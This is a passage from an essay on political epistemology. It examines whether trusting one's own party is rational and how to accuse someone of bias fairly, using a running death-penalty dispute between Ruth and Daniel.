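McKenna imagines a conservative, Catriona, who thinks crime is rising, and a liberal, Laurie, who thinks it is falling. Each relies on what people on their own side say. McKenna suggests that they may be equally reasonable, although one of them must be wrong. But both could be right if Catriona's sources count every offence equally and Laurie's give murder extra weight. They would then disagree only about how to use the word "crime".

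This defence doesn't extend to factual questions. If Daniel asks whether murders fell from 500 to 450, he needs someone who can read a table, and sharing his values doesn't make anyone better at that. Nor does it make anyone better at judging whether executions deter murder.

Woodard, in *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?*, notes that Rini extends the argument to news stories, because anyone who passes on political news has judged it important. Woodard cites the philosopher Alex Worsnip's reply that being good at recognising what is important doesn't make someone good at recognising what is true. Even if Daniel's friends are excellent guides to which stories deserve his attention, he would still need to check whether those stories are true.

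A better argument for trusting one's own side about facts is that people differ in how much evidence they require before asserting something. Van Doorn (2024), in *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information*, takes this argument from the philosopher Maxime Lepoutre. Someone who lives where jobs are scarce may want very strong evidence of a danger before accepting regulations that would close the main employer. If a scientist seems not to care about the jobs, that person may reasonably suspect the scientist of accepting weaker evidence. A simple remedy is to ask the scientist how strong the evidence is. Values shouldn't affect the answer, though they can affect whether a given level of confidence, such as 80 per cent, is enough to act on.

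### When both sides reason alike but only one is right

Neil Levy, who defended myside bias against Stanovich, goes further than Rini. In *Due deference to denialism* (2017), he argues that people who reject what scientists have established about climate change and evolution are often no less rational than people who accept it. People who can't check the science for themselves rely on those who seem competent and well-meaning, and shared politics is one sign that someone means well. Once an issue becomes political, a scientist who states the accepted view can sound like an opponent to conservatives, so they stop listening.

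On this account, liberals and conservatives follow the same procedure, but the people liberals trust get their opinions from large groups of real experts. Levy calls liberals "epistemically luckier" because their beliefs end up much better supported, for reasons that neither side can easily see.

McKenna connects this with two senses of "rational". A belief can be rational because the person formed it well as far as they could tell, or because they formed it in a way that generally leads to the truth. Both tourists are rational in the first sense, the one that matters for blame. If Levy is right, Ruth could prove that Daniel's sources are hopeless without showing that he was to blame for trusting them.

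People are probably not quite so helpless. A tourist can ask a second stranger for directions, or notice that the station isn't where the first one said it was. *What is left of irrationality?* argues that people actively rely on others and can do so well or badly, so those who end up with bad beliefs bear more responsibility than Levy allows. Worsnip objects that Levy and Rini seem to treat trust itself as beyond criticism. If trusting someone were enough to make it rational to believe them, a person could make any opinion rational by trusting a crank who holds it.

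Robert Simpson and Toby Handfield have accused Levy of failing to distinguish between responding rationally to evidence and belonging to a group that gets things right. In *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism* (2025), Levy replies that they have badly mischaracterised his view.

### Whether the values come first

Rini's defence assumes that Daniel has his own values and chose a party that shares them. Woodard argues that most people instead acquire a party early in life, much as they acquire a football team, and that the party then shapes their values. In a study by Paul Goren, party loyalty influenced how much people cared about values such as limited government and equal opportunity, but those values didn't influence party loyalty. Goren and colleagues later found that Republicans supported equal opportunity less after learning that Democrats supported it.

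If that is how Daniel got his values, trusting the party because it shares them is circular. He would be relying on the party to tell him what to want as well as how to get it. Woodard illustrates the difference with Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator. Someone who already wants less poverty might believe Sanders's claim that a $15 minimum wage would reduce it without causing job losses. Someone else might believe there should be a $15 minimum wage simply because Sanders says so, which leaves the value judgement to him as well.

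Other evidence also suggests that parties lead and voters follow. Matthew Levendusky looked at people whose opinion on an issue no longer matched their party's. In 53 per cent of cases they changed their opinion, and in 28 per cent they changed their party. Van Doorn replies that these voters may have supposed that the party's leaders knew more about the issue than they did. This is a fair reply about the details of health insurance, but much less convincing about equality of opportunity, since it isn't clear what a party leader could know about its value that an ordinary voter doesn't.

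Woodard also argues that partisans often trust their party for the wrong reason. Suppose James believes everything his parents say because he wants them to love him, and they happen to always be right. The beliefs he gets from them are true, but he doesn't hold them rationally, because he would have believed his parents even if they were wrong. Similarly, the reliability of Daniel's party doesn't justify his trust in it if he would trust it however unreliable it was.

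A party may not be a reliable guide even to what its supporters want. Lau and Redlawsk measured whether people voted for the candidate who suited them best. In a later study, they found that voters who knew little about politics chose worse when they relied heavily on shortcuts such as party labels. Knowledgeable voters generally chose better with these shortcuts, but they need them less. Even their chance of choosing the candidate who suited them best fell from 77 to 58 per cent when the other party's candidate had unusual views for that party.

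### Trusting too much without wanting to be wrong

Millar (2023), in *Partisan Epistemology and Misplaced Trust*, agrees with Woodard that people often go wrong in relying on their own party, but doesn't think loyalty is usually the reason. In a 2020 survey, 86 per cent of Republicans said they trusted Donald Trump at least "a good amount" about COVID-19, while only 36 per cent said the same of medical experts. Republicans who believed at the time that the disease was no worse than flu may have wanted to fit in, but they may just as well have wanted the truth and thought Trump was telling it. They weren't simply gullible either, since they were quite selective about whom they believed.

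Millar thinks their mistake was a lack of discernment. Discernment means trusting the right people on the right topics to the right extent. They gave too much weight to being on the same political side when they had better sources available. It is reasonable to take a friend's advice about a restaurant, but not to trust a friend over a doctor about a lump.

Van Doorn argues that partisans usually trust their own side because they expect it to be right. They think it has the correct values, and that people in their position know things others don't, as someone from a poor district may know what losing a bus route does to it. If partisans were only trying to belong, a party leader's opposition to an argument should stop it from persuading them. But in an experiment by Ben Tappin and colleagues, people who had voted for Trump or Biden moved towards a persuasive message about as much whether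 or not they knew that their leader disagreed with it. In another, by Anthony Fowler and William Howell, partisans moved somewhat towards positions that the opposing party's leaders had taken.

These results are hard to reconcile with blind loyalty, though the last one also conflicts with Goren's finding that Republicans moved away from values they heard Democrats endorse. But the results don't show that partisans trust their own side the right amount. Van Doorn agrees with Millar that people sometimes give shared politics too much weight, and adds that wanting to be accurate doesn't make anyone infallible.

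He also takes seriously Millar's objection to judging public statements by whether the speaker means us well. A doctor who says on television that a vaccine is safe is talking to everyone. If she lied to the people she disliked, she would also be lying to the people she liked, and would lose their trust when they found out. Conservatives who suspect that she wishes them harm therefore have less reason to doubt what she says in public than what she tells them in private.

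In practice, these accounts differ on what Ruth should say to Daniel. Telling him to be objective will achieve little if he thinks he already is. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a study by the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague in which clear information about a policy made people less likely to follow their party, while encouraging them to think harder made no measurable difference. So Ruth would probably do better to summarise the 200 pages for him.

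### Changing the order of information

An endorsement can influence people by serving as evidence or by distorting how they treat the rest of the evidence. Cohen's experiments can't easily separate these effects, but the order test that Little and Nunnari proposed may be able to.

The test relies on Bayes' rule, under which each piece of information multiplies a person's odds, so the order in which the information arrives doesn't affect the result. Suppose Daniel starts with even odds that a ballot proposition would do more good than harm. He learns that Democrats endorse it, which he thinks is three times as likely if the proposition is good as if it is bad. He then reads an argument against it, which he thinks is half as likely to come up if the proposition is good as if it is bad. The endorsement raises his odds from 1 to 3, and the argument lowers them to 1.5, a probability of 60 per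 cent. If he reads the argument first, his odds fall to 0.5 and then rise to 1.5 when he learns of the endorsement.

Suppose the endorsement makes him want to like the proposition. If he learns of the endorsement before he reads the argument, he may discount the argument, so that it lowers his odds only from 3 to 2.4 and he ends up at 71 per cent. If he reads the argument before he knows what his party thinks, he has no such reason to discount it, and he ends up at 60 per cent.

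The calculation is simplest if the two pieces of information are independent, but they may not be. Perhaps the argument should worry Daniel less once he knows that Democrats have considered it. In that case, if he reads the argument first, the endorsement should reassure him more, because it shows that the argument didn't dissuade them. His conclusion should depend on everything he has learned, regardless of the order.

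Little and Nunnari tried this with American ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties, so they could show people real endorsements from either party. Participants said how likely they were to vote for a proposition, then saw examples of who supported and opposed it, and reasons for or against it. The researchers randomized which party's endorsements participants saw and whether these came before or after the reasons.

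An endorsement from their own party influenced people's voting intentions more than twice as much as a reason in favour did. People also found reasons more persuasive when those reasons supported their party's position, which many researchers would call motivated reasoning. But endorsements had no more influence when they came first, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a substantial effect of order. People also didn't remember reasons better when they suited their party.

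A second experiment left the parties out and told people to argue for or against a proposition. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the proposition, and others learned it afterwards. Among those who learned afterwards, people assigned to argue in favour were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than people assigned to argue against it. Among those who knew from the start, the difference was nearly 12 per cent. Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may lead to motivated reasoning more than partisanship does, and that politicians and activists may be more prone to it than ordinary voters. If so, Ruth and Daniel are most likely to reason badly while they are arguing and accusing each other of bad reasoning.

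This is encouraging for people who follow their party, but it doesn't fully justify their reliance on it. Someone who adopted the party's position regardless of what else they read would also reach the same answer in either order, as would someone who gave every endorsement twice the weight it deserved. The test can detect whether an endorsement distorts how people judge other evidence, but not whether they overrate the endorsement itself. Woodard's criticism of why people trust their party and Millar's criticism of how much they trust it could both still be correct.

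### When the outcome is a preference

Bayes' rule is about beliefs, but the experiments measured voting intentions, which are preferences. There may be no correct answer about how to vote.

If Daniel's values stay the same while he reads, this makes little difference. His vote depends on those values and on his beliefs about what the proposition would do. The order in which he reads the information shouldn't affect those beliefs, so it shouldn't affect his vote.

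But reading can also change what people care about. If Daniel reads about a crime victim and then about a prisoner's childhood, he might feel differently about punishment than if he had read them in the other order. This breaks no rule of probability. Similarly, nobody thinks a drinker has made a mistake because wine tastes worse to them after chocolate than before it.

A vote doesn't seem to be like that, though. Few people would say they supported a law because they happened to read the endorsement first, and most would be embarrassed to discover that this was why. The test therefore still works for preferences, but it relies on consistency instead of Bayes' rule. It can show that people were influenced by something they wouldn't count as a reason, but not which order led to the better vote.

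Little and Nunnari also measured an outcome with a correct answer by paying people to guess accurately how others would vote. Endorsements from people's own party again had no more influence when they came first, and in the arguing experiment the order again mattered, though less. So their findings don't depend entirely on treating a vote like a belief. But a guess about how others will vote isn't a belief about what the proposition would do, and neither outcome shows whether people were biased about the proposition's effects.

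The order test could even be used on a moral question, such as whether murderers deserve to die. A researcher could give everyone the same moral arguments, but tell some people which side they would have to defend before they saw the arguments and tell the others afterwards. If the people told beforehand moved further towards their assigned side, that knowledge would have affected how they treated the arguments, whether or not the question has an answer.

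## Stating a charge of bias fairly

So far Ruth has been the one testing Daniel. She has chosen which of his opinions to examine and which of his explanations to believe. She disagrees with him about most of what they have discussed, so she is a poor choice for an impartial judge.

Partisans seem much more confident than the evidence justifies that the other side is more biased. In the survey by Ditto and colleagues, Democrats and Republicans each thought the other side more biased, and the combination of which side people were on and which side they were judging accounted for about a third of the variation in their answers. In the matched-information tests, which side the material helped accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation, and liberals and conservatives were about equally biased. The studies are too different for an exact comparison.

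### Why people see bias mostly in others

Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this tendency the bias blind spot in 2002. They described several common biases to people and asked how prone they and others were to each. Stanford students thought they were less biased than both the average American and the other students in their seminar. Travellers at an airport thought they were less biased than their fellow travellers. If the members of a group judged themselves accurately, their average rating of themselves would match their average rating of the group.

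Pronin and colleagues then explained to some participants that people tend to rate themselves too favourably, and asked whether this might have affected their own ratings. Most of those who had rated themselves better than average insisted their ratings were accurate. In another experiment, people tended to think better of a test if they had scored well on it. They thought self-interest had influenced the other person's opinion of the test, but not their own.

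Intelligence doesn't seem to reduce the blind spot. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) found that students with greater cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as other students'. They measured ability mainly by self-reported college entrance scores, which may not have been accurate. They also found that people without a blind spot were no better than others at avoiding the biases. So if Ruth begins by admitting that everyone is biased, herself included, her admission gives Daniel no reason to trust her judgement more.

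According to Public Discourse, Kelly's explanation is that we use different methods to judge whether other people are biased and whether we are. Ruth knows that Daniel is a partisan and that partisans tend to believe what suits them, so she expects him to be biased. To judge herself, she asks whether she was being fair, remembers trying to be, and concludes that she was. But people are largely unaware of confirmation bias while it is happening, so she would probably remember trying to be fair even if she had been unfair. Kelly acknowledges in *In Defense of Bias* that the credibility of his claims depends partly on further empirical research.

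The reviewer for Public Discourse, a philosopher who opposes abortion, had seen the two methods used. A colleague who supported abortion rights once told him she didn't understand how he could teach the subject fairly. He asked whether she would be just as puzzled about a teacher who shared her view. She said, "But that's different," and went back to her office.

Friends may not be much help either. An extract from Kelly's book, published in the Princeton Alumni Weekly, discusses Thomas Jefferson's praise of George Washington for never letting interest, friendship or hatred bias his decisions. Kelly remarks that Washington did have biases, and that Jefferson couldn't see some of them because he shared them. If Ruth wants to know whether she has been unfair to Daniel, she should ask someone who disagrees with her about the death penalty.

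Even honest self-examination might miss some biases. Kelly (2025) argues in *Political Epistemology, Rationality, and Externalism about Bias* that what goes on inside people's minds doesn't fully determine what biases they have. If so, the man whose only newspaper was slanted against immigrants couldn't find his bias by examining his own reasoning.

### How opinions about a question affect who seems biased

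Vanity can't be the whole explanation, because even a modest person's view of who is biased depends on what they think is true. Suppose a woman believes she weighs 70 kilograms. If one bathroom scale reads 70 every morning and another reads 72, she will conclude that the second is biased, whereas she would conclude the first was biased if she believed she weighed 72. Either conclusion would be reasonable given what she believed.

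Kelly thinks judgements about people often work this way. One of his examples is the dispute over whether the US Constitution protects a right to abortion. The Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that it does, and in 2022 that it doesn't. Suppose Daniel agrees with the first ruling and Ruth agrees with the second. Daniel may believe that the judges of 2022 misread the Constitution because they disapproved of abortion, while Ruth may believe that the judges of 1973 misread it because they wanted abortion to be legal. They could agree about every detail of the judges' lives and opinions and still disagree about which judges were biased.

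Kelly goes further and argues that in many disagreements, people are rationally required to regard their opponents as biased, even if they know nothing about how those opponents reached their views. He compares someone who refuses to do this to a student who believes his own religion is true but won't say that people with incompatible beliefs are wrong. The student can't consistently hold both positions.

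But the comparison shows only that the student should think other people are *mistaken*. To think they are biased, he would also need a reason to believe that something had pushed their mistakes in a particular direction. If Ruth thinks Daniel has misread one clause of the Constitution, she can put it down to ordinary error, but that explanation is much harder to believe if she thinks he has misread six clauses, each time in the way that suits his party. Even then, Daniel may not be biased, since he may only have trusted the wrong lawyers.

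Ruth also can't cite Daniel's bias as evidence that he is wrong about the Constitution if her only evidence of the bias is her opinion that he is wrong, because she would be counting that opinion twice.

Non-experts find this problem hard to avoid. In Cardiff University's *Samuel Alito and the Ethics of Suspicion*, a critic suspects Justice Alito, who wrote the 2022 decision, of motivated reasoning. But the critic knows much less law than Alito and can't confidently find the flaws in his arguments. The critic could easily find a legal scholar or a liberal judge who says Alito is wrong, but choosing one for that reason would be motivated reasoning too.

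### Whether an unbiased person can ignore the accusation

If Ruth had separate evidence of Daniel's bias, she would have good reason to give his opinion less weight. She might discover, for instance, that he had made up his mind about the Constitution before reading any of it. This wouldn't show that his opinion was false, but she would no longer have to treat it as evidence that she was wrong.

Usually neither side has evidence like this, so Ruth and Daniel can accuse each other with equal justification. Kelly argues that they needn't both become less confident or stop having an opinion. Other things being equal, he thinks, someone who is in fact unbiased is generally in a better position to resist the pressure to do so than someone who is biased. Similarly, a sober woman can know that she is fit to drive, even though a very drunk man may be convinced that he is too.

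The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies with the example of Truenorth, a man who has inherited a reliable sense of direction but has no evidence that he has it. People at a party blindfold him, spin him round and ask him to point north. He gets it right ten times in a row, but nobody tells him the results. If he believes he is pointing north, he is right, and not by accident, but he has no more reason to believe it than a guest who is only guessing. The reviewer concludes that even if unbiased people are more likely to be right, it doesn't follow that they are more rational in holding firm.

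Matheson raises a related objection in *Disagreement, Skepticism, and Begging the Question* (2024). Many philosophers think that if a demon were deceiving you with perfectly convincing illusions, your beliefs would be false but no less rational than they are now. Matheson argues that Kelly doesn't take this intuition seriously enough. If it is right, a biased person may be just as rational as an unbiased person to whom everything seems the same. Kelly replies and defends his claim in *Bias Defended* (2024).

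The example of the sober woman suggests that Kelly has a point, but the woman, unlike Truenorth, has more to go on than how she feels. She remembers drinking water all evening and could take a breath test. Someone accused of political bias is often more like Truenorth, because their main evidence is that they feel unbiased, and biased people feel that too.

Even if Kelly is right, his claim is of little use to Ruth in an argument. "I'm the unbiased one, so I can ignore you" may be true when she says it, but Daniel can say it with the same conviction. Kelly suspects that the problem gets worse with time, because people with accurate views tend to be good at recognising reliable sources and so acquire more accurate views, while people with biased views trust the wrong sources and become more mistaken. Nobody in the second group would notice, since all the sources they trusted would support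 their views.

### When philosophers diagnose each other

Hilary Putnam and Robert Nozick were colleagues in Harvard's philosophy department, and neither could easily accuse the other of being stupid or ill-informed. Nozick had argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that the state should do little more than protect people against force, theft and fraud. Putnam wrote in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that Nozick thought even state schools were morally wrong. On this view, it would be very bad if poor children went without an education because there were no state schools, but helping them would be a matter for private charity.

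Putnam openly admired Nozick's mind and character. He found Nozick's premises about property implausible and poorly supported, but he didn't think bad arguments explained the whole disagreement. He thought each of them found the other lacking in a certain kind of sensitivity. Putnam confessed to "something akin to contempt" for a particular combination of emotions and judgements in Nozick, and supposed that Nozick felt the same about him.

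Putnam's diagnosis might be correct, since someone who doesn't feel strongly enough about a child could fail to see what is wrong with leaving that child illiterate. But Nozick could say that Putnam didn't feel strongly enough about people's right to run their own lives. To decide which of them lacked the proper sensitivity, we would first have to decide how much poverty and liberty matter, which is what they disagreed about. Putnam deserves credit for describing both diagnoses, since most people mention only their own.

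Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, uses "debunking" to mean rejecting what someone says by attributing a bias to them, and asks how often this can make it rational to keep a belief that others dispute. Ruth needs a reason to think that Daniel is biased, but she also needs a reason to think that she is less biased than he is. If they are equally biased, she has as much reason to discount her own opinion as his. The second reason is harder to establish, because research on the blind spot shows that people think they are less biased than others whether or not it is true. Ballantyne concludes that debunking is much less useful for holding on to a disputed belief than people suppose.

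Debunking is also suspiciously easy. Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) points out that people can cite someone's personal stake in a question either to dismiss their opinion or to recommend it. Suppose a woman whose brother was murdered speaks in favour of the death penalty. Daniel may say she is too close to the subject to judge it fairly, while Ruth says she understands it better than anyone. If the next speaker is the mother of a man the state executed by mistake, Ruth and Daniel can swap arguments. Either argument could be right, but they should choose one before they know who will speak.

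### Whether one side could be less rational overall

Ruth might hope to avoid all this by showing that Daniel's side is generally less rational than hers. McKenna asks whether liberals or conservatives could be the less rational side. Many psychologists think neither is, because both form their beliefs in similar ways. Kahan, for example, found that people on both sides tend to accept information that fits their political outlook and resist information that doesn't. This tendency was stronger in people who understood science better.

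McKenna points out that two groups can have the same bias to different degrees. In Kahan's studies, conservatives' doubts about climate change were generally stronger than liberals' doubts about the safety of nuclear power. If that is because conservatives' politics influence them more, liberals' beliefs on these subjects might be more rational than conservatives' beliefs, but they could still be irrational.

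The answer also depends on what "rational" means. If Levy is right, liberals and conservatives may be equally rational about climate change in the sense that matters for blame. But if being rational requires a reliable way of reaching the truth, people who are usually wrong about science aren't rational about it, and people who are usually right may not be either, because they may be right by luck.

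One test for luck is whether a person would have given up the belief if it had been false. McKenna suspects that most liberals would still believe in climate change if it were a myth, because the belief suits their politics. But if the climate weren't warming, most climate scientists probably wouldn't say it was, and liberals who rely on scientists would have heard something different. Another test is whether the person would have had the true belief if things had been slightly different. A liberal might well have doubted climate change if they had grown up conservative, but it is hard to say whether a different upbringing counts as a slight difference.

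McKenna doesn't take a side, but he describes a study by Kahan and colleagues of people who enjoyed learning about science for its own sake. Whatever their politics, these people had more accurate views of risks such as global warming and were more willing to read things that challenged their opinions. So even if Ruth could prove that liberals were less rational on average, she would know very little about Daniel, who might be one of these people.

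### A procedure for making the charge

Ruth can't step outside her own opinions, but she can make an accusation that Daniel is able to check. It should have five parts:

1. **The claim.** Say which of the other person's judgements is biased, and whether it is about facts, values or the meaning of a word.
2. **The standard.** Say what rule the person has broken, such as fitting beliefs to the evidence or treating like cases alike.
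3. **The comparison.** Describe two cases that the person should have judged alike but didn't, or some other evidence that they broke the rule.
4. **The innocent explanation.** Give the best explanation that doesn't involve bias, and say why it fails.
5. **The same test on one's own side.** Look for the same fault in oneself and one's allies, and report the result.

When Ruth first called Daniel biased, she said he would have praised her study if murders had gone up, but that was only a guess. Suppose she now finds a message he sent her a month earlier, calling a study of another state convincing. That study found that murders fell after the state abolished the death penalty. Both studies compared murders in a single state in the ten years before and the ten years after a change in the law. Daniel's objection to Ruth's study was that murder rates rise and fall for all sorts of reasons, so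 a comparison of this kind proves nothing.

The claim at issue is Daniel's judgement of how much a before-and-after comparison can show, which doesn't depend on whether executions are just. The standard is that he should apply the same criticism to any study with the same fault. The comparison is between his reactions to the two studies.

Daniel has two good innocent explanations. The first is that he already doubted that executions deter murder, so he was entitled to suspect a mistake in a study that found they do. But he criticised the method, which was the same in both studies, rather than saying that the result was surprising. The second is that he may have learned about the problem with such comparisons after he sent the message. Ruth can check this by asking whether he still trusts the study he sent. If he says he doesn't, she should drop the charge. If he says he does, and the only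 difference he can name between the studies is that his "makes more sense", the charge stands.

The charge is modest, and Ruth can estimate how much it matters. Suppose Daniel started out thinking there was a 20 per cent chance that executions deter murder, and that one study should raise his odds by a factor of 2.3 and the other should lower them by the same factor. If he counts both, he should still think the chance is 20 per cent. If he counts only the one he likes, he will think it is about 10 per cent. Ruth has given him a reason to move back from 10 per cent to 20, but not to support the death penalty.

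She still has to test herself, so she looks up her reply to his message and finds that she dismissed his study because "murders go up and down all the time". Her fault doesn't excuse his, but she can no longer say that he is the biased one. She can fairly say that each of them rejected the other's study for a problem that their own study shares. This charge is true, and he is more likely to accept it than her original accusation.

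Now suppose Ruth and Daniel both accept an estimate that two of every hundred people their state executes are innocent, and Ruth still supports the death penalty. Daniel says that only a biased person could know this and not change her mind.

He has trouble with the first part of the procedure, because Ruth hasn't denied or played down any fact. He objects to her judgement that giving ninety-eight murderers what they deserve is worth the deaths of two innocent people. That is a value judgement, so he can't say it conflicts with the evidence. He could try to show that she is inconsistent. Ruth has a lot of sympathy for the police, so he asks whether she would accept the same risk of error for police officers accused of murder. She says she would, and reminds him that she refused to sign a petition to spare a local officer from execution.

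The innocent explanation is that Ruth cares more than Daniel does about giving murderers what they deserve. This fits everything she has said, and he has no evidence against it.

Applying the test to his own side is also awkward for Daniel. He supports parole for murderers who seem to have reformed, although he knows a few will kill again. He thinks a second chance for the others is worth that risk. If accepting some innocent deaths for the sake of something else made a person biased, he would be biased too. He replies that it is worse for the state to kill an innocent person than to fail to stop someone else from doing it. Many people agree with him, but Ruth doesn't, and her disagreement isn't evidence of bias. Daniel should withdraw the charge and try to persuade her that the distinction matters.
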